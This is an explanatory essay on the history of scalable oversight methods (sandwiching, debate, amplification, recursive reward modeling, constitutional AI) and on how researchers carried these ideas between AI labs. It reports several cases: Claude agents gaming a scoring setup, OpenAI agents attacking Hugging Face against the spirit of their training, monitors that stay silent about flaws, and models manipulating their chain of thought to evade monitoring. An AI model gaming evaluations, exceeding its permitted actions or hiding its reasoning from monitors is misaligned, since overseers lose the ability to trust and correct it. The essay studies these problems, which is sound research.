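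Anthropic later changed the constitution substantially. In 2026, Irving described it to Reed as mostly virtue ethics and general explanation, with a few hard rules (he recalled five).

### Sandwiching

The 2018 proposals were all meant for models more capable than people, so researchers could not test them properly until such models existed. A month before the constitutional AI paper, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this problem with an experimental design called sandwiching, which follows a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts.

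Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any doctor, along with a lot of outdated and false claims. People with no medical training try to get it to give only sound advice, without consulting doctors or medical books. Doctors check the results once these people think they have succeeded. The researchers then improve the method and try again, until the method works on the first try without the doctors' help.

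The first experiment was simpler, in that participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered 100 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, which covers many subjects. The other answered 100 questions from QuALITY, a reading test about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes for each.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 57% | 49% |
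| Model alone, best version | 66% | 67% |
| Participant with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four participants with the model, weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

Participants learned to ask the model about each option separately, resetting the conversation in between so that an earlier answer would not influence the next one. On the reading test, they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the story. Even so, when the four MMLU participants together reached the highest possible confidence, 19% of their answers were wrong.

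Each group had started with five people. Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each because these two scored 84% and 89% on their own, better than the model. Excluding them was reasonable because the design requires people who need help, but it made it harder to see cases where the model's help was useless.

A later study, *Confirmation Bias*, raises a more serious doubt about experiments of this kind. After reanalysing an earlier positive result from a simple protocol, its authors suggested that people had often answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model told them. A rough sum shows how well this could work on MMLU. Suppose a participant knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest. Alone, she scores 57%. If she accepts the model's answer whenever she would have guessed, and the model is right 57% of the time, she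 scores

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75

This matches the result in the table, even though she never catches a mistake by the model. The calculation assumes that she can tell which questions she knows the answers to, and that the model does as well on the questions she finds hard as on the others. Participants' notes show that they did more than defer to the model. Still, a score higher than either the person or the model gets alone does not prove that the person supervised the model, and she would defer to models more as they improve.

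Bowman and colleagues treated plain conversation as a baseline. They listed debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling among the methods to test next, and Bowman concentrated on debate.

### Debate comes by way of New York

Debate reached Anthropic partly through New York University. Sam Bowman and Ethan Perez were both there in April 2022, when *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reported the group's first attempt. People who had not read a story saw one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and the arguments did not help them choose. That October, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, which did not help either. Bowman was still listed at the university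 on that paper, but Perez was not among its authors. The sandwiching paper, which both men had worked on at Anthropic, came out a month later.

Bowman explained the resulting research agenda in his 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. He called it a fork of the 2018 debate paper and of related work by Irving, Askell, Beth Barnes and Evan Hubinger, to which he said his group owed "a big debt". Several things had changed:

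- The debaters and the judge have an ordinary conversation, and no rules narrow it to one disputed point.
- The judge considers the whole exchange.
- Researchers train the judge on many questions with known answers.
- The judge can leave a question undecided if neither side has fully made its case.

The most ambitious promise of the 2018 debate game was that one short path through a huge tree of arguments could settle a question. Bowman's version gives this up because its judge has to understand a complete argument. He said "we're stuck" if the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for anyone to follow.

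In return, it works better against obfuscated arguments, the long false arguments that Barnes's team could not defeat. A judge who cannot follow an argument no longer has to declare a winner. Barnes and Christiano had pointed out that rejecting long arguments means rejecting true ones too. Bowman accepted that loss because he cared more about trusting the answers he got than about getting an answer to every question.

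### Experiments with human and AI debaters

The group first tried the new rules with people in every role, in an experiment reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023). Julian Michael and Salsabila Mahdi, who shared first authorship with David Rein, were at the university, while Bowman by then worked for both the university and Anthropic. The group recruited 19 people, 12 from the university's debating team. Debaters argued for a right or a wrong answer to a question about a science fiction story that the judge had not read. They could reveal short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine.

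The judge decided when to stop, and received a score of

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability she gave to the right answer and t is the number of times she asked for another round. If she ends the first round at 50%, she scores −1. If she is certain and right, she scores 0. Each extra round therefore costs a twentieth of the difference between having no idea and being certain, which discourages her from reading the whole story one quotation at a time.

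Judges were right 84% of the time in debates and 74% of the time when they could talk to only one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debates were also about a third shorter. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important point, and in 33% the judge had stopped too early. Both might improve with practice. But Bowman found the result reassuring and also "somewhat worrying", because the students had practised for months and judges were still confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of the questions. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than a single adviser.

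Ansh Radhakrishnan then led an attempt at Anthropic to train models to debate. Each debater, a version of Claude 2, wrote one long argument without seeing its opponent's, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for raising the judge's confidence in its answer. The judge, another copy of Claude 2, was trained on the correct answers. As the debaters became more persuasive, the judge's accuracy rose from 73% to 78%. A similar judge that saw no arguments was right about 67% of the time. The improvement was modest, but Anthropic had trained its debaters, which DeepMind's larger 2024 study did not do.

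*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the best-known experiment in this series. Akbir Khan, who led it, was at University College London, and John Hughes was at Speechmatics and in the MATS research programme. Bowman and Radhakrishnan were at Anthropic, and Perez was at both Anthropic and the research organisation FAR AI. Khan thanked Barnes and Nat McAleese, who worked at DeepMind and later at OpenAI, for discussions over the years.

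The task was again QuALITY, with two possible answers and a judge who could not see the story. Each debate lasted three rounds. In the main test, both debaters were GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model chose the most persuasive one.

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then compared 20 debaters of varying persuasiveness and found that the judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. With a single adviser, greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate, because it helped more when the adviser was arguing for a wrong answer. The debate result is some of the best evidence for the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, since selecting arguments only for how convincing they were led to more accurate verdicts.

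Letting human judges ask questions during the debate made no difference to their accuracy. Irving had come to consider such questions essential, but he had seen a debate fail because the judge misunderstood the question being debated. That kind of misunderstanding is less likely in a reading test with two clear answers.

The debaters' advantage was also unusual, because they had read the story and software ensured that their quotations were genuine. Without that check, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way of knowing. Khan and colleagues also noted that RLHF had already made their models tend towards honesty, so the results may not apply to a deceptive model.

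DeepMind found that debate had much weaker effects when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain why. It paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming and logic problems. One model proposed an answer, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings, including one made up of two Claude models, and had no effect in the other two. The score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

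Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them, though five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also found that rebuttals added nothing and that a single critique provided most of the benefit. The useful part of debate in these tests was therefore similar to the critic in Leike's recursive reward modeling.

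### Leike continues Superalignment at Anthropic

Leike joined Anthropic on 28 May 2024, having resigned from OpenAI earlier that month. Mobile World Live quoted his announcement that his new team would "work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research". All three had been part of Superalignment, and he said he was excited to "continue the super alignment mission". With his arrival, three of the six people who wrote the 2017 preference paper had moved to Anthropic. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had worked with Leike at OpenAI on weak-to-strong generalization and prover-verifier games, followed him to Anthropic and co-wrote its 2026 papers on automated research.

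Two months after the move, Leike (2024) reviewed the results of his OpenAI experiments in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one test of the critic for computer code, people had to say whether a program was correct without running it. They did better on average with the critic's help, but the difference could have been chance, and Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'". This test was more important than whether the critic could find bugs that people had planted, because recursive reward modeling depends on more accurate judgements.

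Leike also described how to measure progress when nobody knows the right answer. One way is to take a model's work and insert a flaw. The researchers don't know how good the original was, but they can be fairly sure the altered version is worse, so they can check whether the supervisor notices. Another is to train a model to insert flaws that are as subtle and as serious as possible. CriticGPT's training had relied on flaws inserted by people, and he warned that it is hard to make such flaws resemble natural ones.

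His main goal was still to build an automated alignment researcher, and he still thought people would find good alignment research easier to recognise than to produce.

Much of the talk was about elicitation, which means getting a model to use all of its abilities on a task. Leike made what he called the "bold claim" that solving elicitation would also solve much of the problem of deception. If bad behaviour is easier to detect than to carry out, a monitor that uses all of its ability should catch a model of similar size. And a model that uses all of its ability on its task has none left for plotting. Leike conceded that a model might wait and misbehave only rarely, though it would still need some effort to decide when.

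The argument about monitors holds only if a monitor reports what it finds. OpenAI's experiments with summaries had suggested that a model may detect flaws without mentioning them. Better elicitation is supposed to fix this, but if the monitor is deceptive, developers need to solve deception before they can trust its reports.

### Claude agents study weak supervision

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents had outperformed its researchers on a problem from Leike's OpenAI programme: how to train a strong model with only a weak model's labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. OpenAI's method had done worst on this kind of task.

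The weak teacher had half a billion parameters, and the strong student had four billion. Each agent worked on an isolated system, where it proposed ideas, wrote code, trained models and sent predictions away for scoring. The agents shared their findings on a forum.

Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods. Their best result recovered 23% of the performance gap between the weak teacher and a student trained on correct labels. Within five days, the agents recovered 97%. If the teacher scored 60% and a student trained on correct labels scored 90%, the researchers' best method would bring the student to 67% and the agents' to 89%. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

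Most of the agents' ideas were simple, but the researchers called one of them, which recovered 75%, "alien". This method trains only on the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit how the strong model groups similar examples. People still helped by giving each agent a different starting direction. Without this, the agents soon converged on a few ideas and made slower progress.

The result was hard to transfer. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming, but another leading method failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance.

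The agents also cheated. On the mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, which let them score well without using the weak teacher. On the programming problems, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were usually right. Wen and colleagues therefore left both subjects out of the main search. But that search allowed unlimited submissions, and some agents tried many random starting points and picked the one that happened to score best.

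The 97% result therefore shows that agents can search very effectively when a computer can score each attempt. Leike's plan at OpenAI had relied on people to judge the research, but here a computer could do it because the researchers had the correct labels. Wen and colleagues acknowledged that most alignment research cannot be scored this way, and argued that designing good tests was becoming the main bottleneck.

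### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic presented its next report, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), as building on this experiment. In it, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. They chose these problems because public benchmarks exist for them, and contrasted them with problems that are hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight.

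For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The researchers made cheating harder this time:

- Before seeing any results, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, which it could not change afterwards.
- A second model read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model.
- The agents never saw one of the benchmarks, which the researchers kept back to check whether the improvement was real.
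- A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The researchers measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour an agent's method closed on each of three to five benchmarks, then combined these figures into a score with a geometric mean. With two benchmarks, a method that closes 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other scores √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, and a method that makes no progress on one scores zero. The geometric mean rewards agents for changing the behaviour itself instead of learning to pass one test.

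The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 alignment researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues did not consider this a fair contest, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a separate test, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

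## How do the labs' versions differ in what they assume?

All the methods the labs adopted use AI to help supervise AI, but each can fail at a different point. For example, suppose a model has rewritten an online shop's login system, changing 10,000 lines of code, and someone has to decide whether the shop should use it.

The change has one serious bug. When a customer forgets her password, the shop emails her a link that should stop working after an hour. One file creates the link and relies on a second file to check the time, but the second is written as if the first had already checked it. Anyone who finds an old email can therefore take over the account. Each file looks sensible by itself, and the tests pass because they all use fresh links.

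### One bug, four methods

In iterated amplification, a person splits the job of judging the change into questions for copies of the model, then combines their answers into a verdict. The copies look for flaws only where her questions direct them. If she cuts the change into 100 pieces of 100 lines and asks about each, every answer can be right and she can still miss the bug, because no single piece contains it. Asking about every pair of pieces would take another 4,950 questions, and asking about every group of three would take 161,700 more. A good engineer would instead ask which code checks the time. A model that learns to imitate her and the copies working together will tend to leave out whatever she left out.

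In debate, nobody plans how to split the task. One debater argues that the shop can safely use the change, and the other, which gains by exposing a bug, looks for the best reason why not. The second debater names the two files and says that a week-old link still works. The judge reads a few lines from each file and decides who is right.

To show how such an opponent helps, Irving gave Reed the example of Robert Moses, a New York official who drafted state bills with trick clauses that gave him power. Nobody noticed the clauses until the bills had passed. An opponent as skilled as Moses would have pointed them out. But if the opposing debater misses the bug, or suspects a problem and can't say where it is, the judge has no good reason to reject the change.

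In recursive reward modeling with critic models, the user decides which qualities of a code change matter, such as speed and security, and trains critics to report on each. She checks their criticisms and grades the whole change, and her grades train the reward model for the next coding model. Saunders and colleagues gave a reason to expect this to work: "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs". For example, once a critic mentions old links, the user can try one.

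The bug goes unnoticed only if the user's list of what matters doesn't cover it and the critic then misses it too. The critic may have been trained only on short programs, as CriticGPT was. Leike and colleagues expected the user to do a smaller share of the work with each added level, and to leave more of the details to her helpers as she came to trust them.

Anthropic's 2022 Constitutional AI experiment dealt with harmful answers in conversation, so applying it to code is an extrapolation. People would write principles, for example that code should protect customers' accounts. A model would then compare two versions of the change against a principle and pick one. Nobody splits the task, and no person looks at the code. If both versions contain the bug, the comparison can't penalise it. If only one does, catching it depends on a single model, which may miss the same errors as the model that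 wrote the code.

### A real reviewer at OpenAI

OpenAI faces a version of this task every day. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that AI systems soon produce more code than people can check thoroughly, and that developers "cannot assume that code-generating systems are trustworthy or correct". In a talk of the same title, Trębacz (2025), who earlier worked on GopherCite and CriticGPT, said that a model reviews every change proposed to OpenAI's internal code. More than 80% of developers' reactions to the reviews were positive, but that figure doesn't measure how many bugs the model missed.

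The reviewer did significantly better when it could see the whole code base than when it saw only the changed lines, which is a reason not to judge software in isolated pieces. In the shop's code, the file that should check the time could easily be an old one that the change doesn't touch.

OpenAI uses the same model, Codex, to write code and to review it. Leike and colleagues had similarly suggested in 2018 that all the agents in their series might be copies of one agent. A copy is as capable as the model that wrote the code, but it may make the same mistakes. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious bug. A reviewer that catches 80% of them lets 4 through, but a copy that catches only 30% lets 14 through. Trębacz also warned that developers may rely on the reviewer too much and that models may learn to game its checks.

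### Five assumptions

The table compares how much each method depends on five assumptions. These are rough judgements, and some vary with the version of the method. The last column shows which labs relied on each assumption and when that changed.

| Assumption | Amplification | Debate | Recursive reward modeling | Constitutional AI | Labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions decompose completely | Heavily | In part | In part (only the evaluation) | Hardly | OpenAI from 2018, less after it turned to critic models in 2022 |
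| Evaluation is easier than production | Hardly, if it trains by imitation | In part | Heavily | Heavily | DeepMind from 2018, OpenAI more from 2021, Anthropic more from 2024 |
| Honest arguments win | Hardly | Heavily | In part | Hardly | OpenAI from 2018 to about 2021, Anthropic from about 2022, DeepMind most clearly in its 2025 plan |
| Helper models are trustworthy | Heavily | Hardly | Heavily | Heavily | Anthropic from 2022, when a model replaced human judges of harm |
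| Good behaviour generalises beyond supervised cases | In part | In part | In part | Heavily | Anthropic from 2022, OpenAI more from 2023 |

Debate requires little trust in the debaters, because each only has to try to win. It requires more trust when a model replaces the human judge, as DeepMind's 2025 plan proposes for most cases. In recursive reward modeling, the user can check each criticism she receives, but she has to trust the critic when it reports no flaws.

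All four methods rely on generalisation to handle cases that people never judge. Constitutional AI relies on it most, because its few written principles have to cover situations their writers never considered.

The assumption that evaluating work is easier than producing it has become harder to defend, particularly in programming. In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen AI team argued that checking whether an agent's code does what the user meant had become harder than producing the code, according to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a blog post about the team's paper.

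This doesn't contradict what Saunders and colleagues wrote about bugs. The user needs only one test to confirm that an old link still works, but she has to consider everything that could go wrong to confirm that 10,000 lines contain no serious bug. Whether the change has a serious bug is also a yes-or-no question, and Leike and colleagues proposed asking for an explanation when a question is of that kind. Here, an explanation helps with only one of these answers, because she can easily check "yes, old links still work", while "no, I found nothing" gives her nothing to check.

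Leike and colleagues also cited the widely held but unproved belief that the complexity classes P and NP differ, which would mean that some solutions are easier to check than to find. That supports their assumption for problems whose correct answers have short proofs. Sound programs seldom come with a short proof that they are sound, although a bug is a short proof that a program is faulty.

### Would debate and amplification fail together?

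In the 2018 discussion under Vika's post, Christiano wrote that he and Irving considered debate "nearly equivalent to iterated amplification", so that probably both would work or neither would. They found this encouraging because the two methods raised similar research questions, which suggested those questions were worth studying. But it also makes the second method a weak backup if the first fails. If each had a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be 64% if they were independent, but only 40% if they always succeeded or failed together.

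Amplification and debate are most alike when amplification uses reinforcement learning. The model gives two answers, and a person asks it subquestions to decide which is better. A debate judge also compares two answers, using what the models tell her. But a debater makes whatever claim helps its side, while a model in amplification is rewarded for answering the subquestion well. Both methods need a chain of small steps from the verdict down to something a person can check, which neither would have if an expert could only sense that a login system was unsafe and couldn't say why.

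With imperfect participants, though, the two methods can give different results. A good debate opponent finds the two files even if the person running the amplification never thinks to ask about them, but someone patient enough to ask about all 4,950 pairs will find a bug that a weak opponent overlooks. Christiano's prediction is therefore more plausible for extremely capable models than for those tested so far. Researchers also haven't compared the two methods fairly, since they have run many debates between models but have done much less to test amplification on hard questions that people split up themselves.

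Later work supports the pessimistic half of the prediction better than the optimistic half. Irving told Reed that obfuscated arguments could defeat amplification and constitutional AI as well as debate. In constitutional AI, for instance, the judging model might prefer the version of the login system with the more convincing account of its security because it can't find the flaw in that account. Nobody has yet shown debate and amplification both working on tasks people cannot judge.

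Constitutional AI can succeed without finding every flaw if good behaviour generalises well enough. The coding model then won't hide bugs on purpose, even where nobody could catch it, though it could still leave the password link unchecked by mistake.

### What doesn't count as amplification?

Christiano's two-step framework offers a test of Leike's remark, in the same discussion, that it wasn't obvious what wouldn't count as amplification. To qualify, a method needs both amplification and distillation, each feeding the other. Several methods fail this test:

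- **Ordinary RLHF.** The person who judges the code has no more help in the tenth round than in the first.
- **Factored cognition by itself.** People split up a question but don't train a model on the results.
- **Weak-to-strong generalization.** The teacher is weaker than the student.
- **CriticGPT as OpenAI tested it.** McAleese and colleagues gave reviewers a helper but did not use the assisted reviews to train the next coding model.

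Debate, which Leike had counted as an example, does not obviously fit either.

But Leike had a point, because the definition still covers many different methods. Christiano wrote that "the human isn't really an essential part" and thought it reasonably likely that the process would start from a simple core of reasoning that accepts correction, rather than from a person. The definition doesn't require a sensible decomposition either. Someone could "split" the task of writing the login system by asking for two attempts and keeping the better one. Repeating this is ordinary trial and error, and a model trained this way can learn to exploit whoever picks the winner. So even if a method counts as amplification, it may not catch the bug.

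### What the labs share in 2026

By August 2026 Irving saw the same broad strategy at all three labs. He told Reed that each combines character training with some version of scalable oversight, "plus a lot of monitoring". In scalable oversight, models help supervise themselves so that supervision keeps pace with their abilities. Character training tries to give them good values and dispositions so that they do this well, and monitoring is meant to catch what goes wrong. Irving thought this could work but knew of no strong argument that it would.

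The labs differ in how they train character. According to Irving, Anthropic relies more on explaining what good behaviour is, while OpenAI uses many more rules and puts more weight on corrigibility (here, deferring to people). He was less sure what Google DeepMind was doing. He described all three labs from outside, and his new organisation's case for funding theory depends partly on the labs neglecting it.

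OpenAI's own account of its training is close to his. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, an essay by the company's chief scientist, describes two main kinds of alignment training:

- **Rewarding good behaviour.** During reinforcement learning, usually a model judges another model's actions against a preference model or a written specification or constitution. This closely resembles the second stage of constitutional AI.
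- **Building on human text.** Developers choose training data or a persona that strengthens good behaviour the model has already picked up from what people have written.

Pachocki considers the first kind very effective on average but brittle in situations training did not cover. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, they kept to a boundary against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of their training. The second kind can fail because a model trained hard enough on difficult goals may learn to bend good-sounding reasoning to reach them. He calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment, which makes the last assumption in the table central to OpenAI's current approach.

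Neither kind of training involves decomposition or debate. The ideas of 2018 are easier to recognise in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, an undated statement from when the reasoning model o1 was new. It says AI-written critiques help people notice flaws and calls scalable oversight a focus of the company's work. OpenAI believed that greater intelligence could help align superintelligence but described this as "not yet proven".

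The same statement suggests keeping a "favorable balance" between the strength of a reward model and that of the model it trains. Irving's example from Go shows why the balance matters. A program that trains long enough against one weak opponent learns tricks that work only on that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player. Similarly, a coding model trained against a fixed reviewer could learn to write bugs that the reviewer misses.

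Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, which its safety team still recommended in July 2026, gives debate a larger role than Irving's summary suggests. Anthropic's constitution fits his account of character training. Anthropic's 2026 experiments with Claude agents use models to do alignment research, which he did not list.

The labs' most visible common ground is monitoring. Researchers from all three co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts or answers. Beth Barnes, by then at METR, was another author. The paper's subtitle calls this a "new and fragile opportunity".

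Pachocki calls such monitoring OpenAI's primary bet for checking how its models generalise, and says that checking whether alignment training has worked is arguably more important at present than the training methods themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also covers isolating models during research and blocking dangerous uses. Its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) adds fixed tests and adversarial auditing, which means deliberately trying to expose bad behaviour.

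Reading the chain of thought gives the shop a check that none of the four methods includes. If the coding model wrote in its reasoning that it would leave the time unchecked, a monitor could catch the bug without understanding the code. But the reasoning wouldn't reveal the bug if the model never noticed the gap between the two files.

Pachocki also reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on this kind of monitoring. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which OpenAI often has to supervise, and this makes it harder to separate the reasoning it leaves alone from the output it trains. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down.

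## Did people carry the ideas, or would the labs have reached them anyway?

People who changed jobs largely determined which of the three methods each lab worked on, but when the work expanded depended more on how soon language models became good enough to help. The general idea of using AI to judge AI would probably have reached all three labs even if nobody had moved. Debate depended most on particular people, although Google DeepMind kept working on it after Geoffrey Irving left.

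### What each explanation predicts

If people carry ideas, a lab should start work on a method after hiring someone who knows it. That person's old lab should then do less of that work, and papers from the two labs should share authors. If labs instead learn from published papers, or reach the same ideas because they face the same problem with similar models, work should also appear at labs that have hired nobody connected with the method, and several labs should start at about the same time.

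Arrivals and departures are imperfect tests of whether people carried the ideas. A lab that already wants to work on a method will look for someone who knows it. OpenAI had studied amplification for years before it hired Jan Leike, and Anthropic began publishing on scalable oversight in 2022, before he moved there. People may also leave because a lab is losing interest in their work, as Leike's complaints about OpenAI suggest.

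### Twelve careers

Some of the dates in the table come from the researchers themselves. Irving says in *Reflections on AISI* that he left DeepMind in December 2023, four months before he started in government. William Saunders's Alignment Forum profile dates his resignation from OpenAI to 15 February 2024, and METR's page about him adds that he had earlier worked at Google and Ought. Fortune (2025) reported John Schulman's two moves.

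| Researcher | Moves | Later work on supervising AI |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI from 2017 to early 2021, then the Alignment Research Center; US AI Safety Institute by 2024 | Theory of how to extract what a model knows |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google Brain to OpenAI in 2017; DeepMind from about 2019 to December 2023; UK government from April 2024; Resolution in 2026 | Debate, at DeepMind and in government |
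| Jan Leike | DeepMind to OpenAI in early 2021; Anthropic in May 2024 | Critic models, weak-to-strong generalization, automated research |
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI to Anthropic around the start of 2021 | Co-wrote Anthropic's 2022 papers |
| Amanda Askell | OpenAI to Anthropic around the start of 2021 | Constitutional AI |
| Beth Barnes | OpenAI from 2019; later founded METR | Evaluating models from outside the labs |
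| William Saunders | Ought to OpenAI in 2021; left in February 2024; later METR for a time | Critic models, then tools for looking inside models |
| Nat McAleese | DeepMind to OpenAI between 2022 and 2024 | CriticGPT |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Left OpenAI by August 2024 for Anthropic | Automated research |
| Jeff Wu | Left OpenAI by August 2024 | Unclear |
| John Schulman | OpenAI to Anthropic in August 2024; left by February 2025 | Unclear |
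| Sam Bowman | New York University to Anthropic in 2022; worked for both in 2023 | Debate |

The departures from OpenAI between 2019 and 2021 influenced one another, so they provide less evidence on this question than the same number of unrelated moves would. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in spring 2021, Christiano wrote that he had left largely to do more theoretical work, and that he would probably have gone sooner if Irving's departure hadn't left him managing the alignment team. He also wrote that it was "definitely not a complete coincidence" that he left around the same time as others, because many of the people he used to talk to had gone and he had less reason to stay.

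Christiano also wrote that his team still existed, now under Leike. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who taught Christiano as an undergraduate, credits him and Amodei with helping to start OpenAI's safety group. The lab's alignment work continued after these two founders left, but its main method changed when the leader did. The change was partly just in name, since Wu and colleagues described their method for summarizing books as both iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling.

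### Who had worked on the problem elsewhere?

The next table lists 14 important papers, with two from 2018 sharing a row. Its last column gives authors who had already worked on one of the three methods, or on RLHF, at another organisation.

| Paper | Lab | Authors with earlier work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences, 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | None needed to move, since the labs wrote it together |
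| Debate and amplification, 2018 | OpenAI | None |
| Recursive reward modeling, 2018 | DeepMind | None, but Leike, Martic and Legg had co-written the 2017 paper |
| Book summaries, 2021 | OpenAI | Leike (DeepMind) |
| Self-critiquing models, 2022 | OpenAI | Leike (DeepMind), Saunders (Ought) |
| Sparrow, 2022 | DeepMind | Irving (OpenAI) |
| Sandwiching, 2022 | Anthropic | Amodei, Askell and Brown (OpenAI), Bowman and Perez (New York University) |
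| Constitutional AI, 2022 | Anthropic | Amodei, Askell and Brown (OpenAI), among others |
| Doubly-efficient debate, 2023 | DeepMind | Irving (OpenAI) |
| Weak-to-strong generalization, 2023 | OpenAI | Leike (DeepMind) |
| CriticGPT, 2024 | OpenAI | Leike, McAleese and Trębacz (DeepMind) |
| Weak models judging strong ones, 2024 | DeepMind | None of the lead authors, but Brown-Cohen had written with Irving |
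| Automated weak-to-strong research, 2026 | Anthropic | Kirchner (OpenAI) |

Nine of the ten papers published after 2018 have such an author. This is weaker evidence that people carried the ideas than it looks, because long author lists make overlap likely. If 5% of researchers in the field had a history of this kind, a paper with 51 authors, such as the one on constitutional AI, would include at least one of them by chance 93% of the time. For a paper with three authors, the figure would be 14%. Irving's name on the three-author paper on doubly-efficient debate is therefore better evidence than Amodei's on the 51-author paper.

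Author lists also don't reliably show when people worked at a lab. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper lists Askell and Christiano as authors, though both had left the company about a year earlier.

### How the transfers score

Each of the seven transfers below involved at least one author in common. They differ on the other two predictions.

| What moved, and with whom | Did work begin after the arrival? | Did it fade at the old place? |
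|---|---|---|
| Debate, OpenAI to DeepMind (Irving) | Yes, slowly | Yes, by 2021 |
| Recursive reward modeling, DeepMind to OpenAI (Leike) | Yes | Yes |
| Amplification and debate, OpenAI to Anthropic (Amodei, Askell) | In part, with different methods | Yes, by 2021 |
| Debate, New York University to Anthropic (Bowman) | Yes | No |
| Training models to criticise, DeepMind to OpenAI (McAleese) | No, OpenAI already had critic models | No |
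| Debate, DeepMind to the UK government (Irving) | Yes | No |
| Weak-to-strong generalization and automated research, OpenAI to Anthropic (Leike, Kirchner) | Yes | Unclear |

In five of the seven cases, work began at a lab after the person arrived, but in only three did it clearly fade at the lab they had left. This makes sense, because someone who leaves a lab takes their knowledge with them, but the colleagues who stay still have it too. Debate faded at OpenAI only after Irving, Barnes and Christiano had all stopped working on it there. Recursive reward modeling is the clearest case of work that faded after one person left, because Shane Legg and Tom Everitt, who had helped write the proposal, stayed at DeepMind.

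Seven cases are too few for a statistical test, particularly when Leike and Irving account for four of them. The ideas in the last row could also have spread through published work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) cites Leike and Ilya Sutskever's 2023 plan in its opening sentence. Anyone at Anthropic could have read that plan whether or not the company hired the people who wrote it, although Kirchner had worked on the OpenAI programme himself.

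DeepMind's 2018 proposal isn't in the table because it didn't involve anyone changing labs. By Christiano's account, Leike's team reached recursive reward modeling mostly independently. That suggests shared conditions led to similar ideas, but OpenAI and DeepMind were already working together, so people could have carried ideas between them without changing employers.

### Debate without Irving

Debate research continued at DeepMind after Irving left in December 2023, which suggests that it didn't depend on him. The lab's large test of debating models came out seven months later, but this is weak evidence because the researchers may have started the experiments while he was still there. The April 2025 safety plan is stronger evidence, because it came out 16 months after he left and made debate the main focus of the lab's oversight research.

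Irving told Reed that safety researchers each tend to think they are the only person pursuing a particular agenda. If one of them left for government, he said, "probably the lab would pick up the slack" to some degree. He was trying to persuade researchers to leave the labs, so he had a reason to play down the effect of their leaving, but DeepMind did roughly what he described.

This shows that DeepMind could continue the work without Irving, but not that it could have started it without him. Irving also kept working on debate after he left. His author page on a forum lists two posts about it from June 2025, when he was working for the UK government.

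### Anthropic's route through New York

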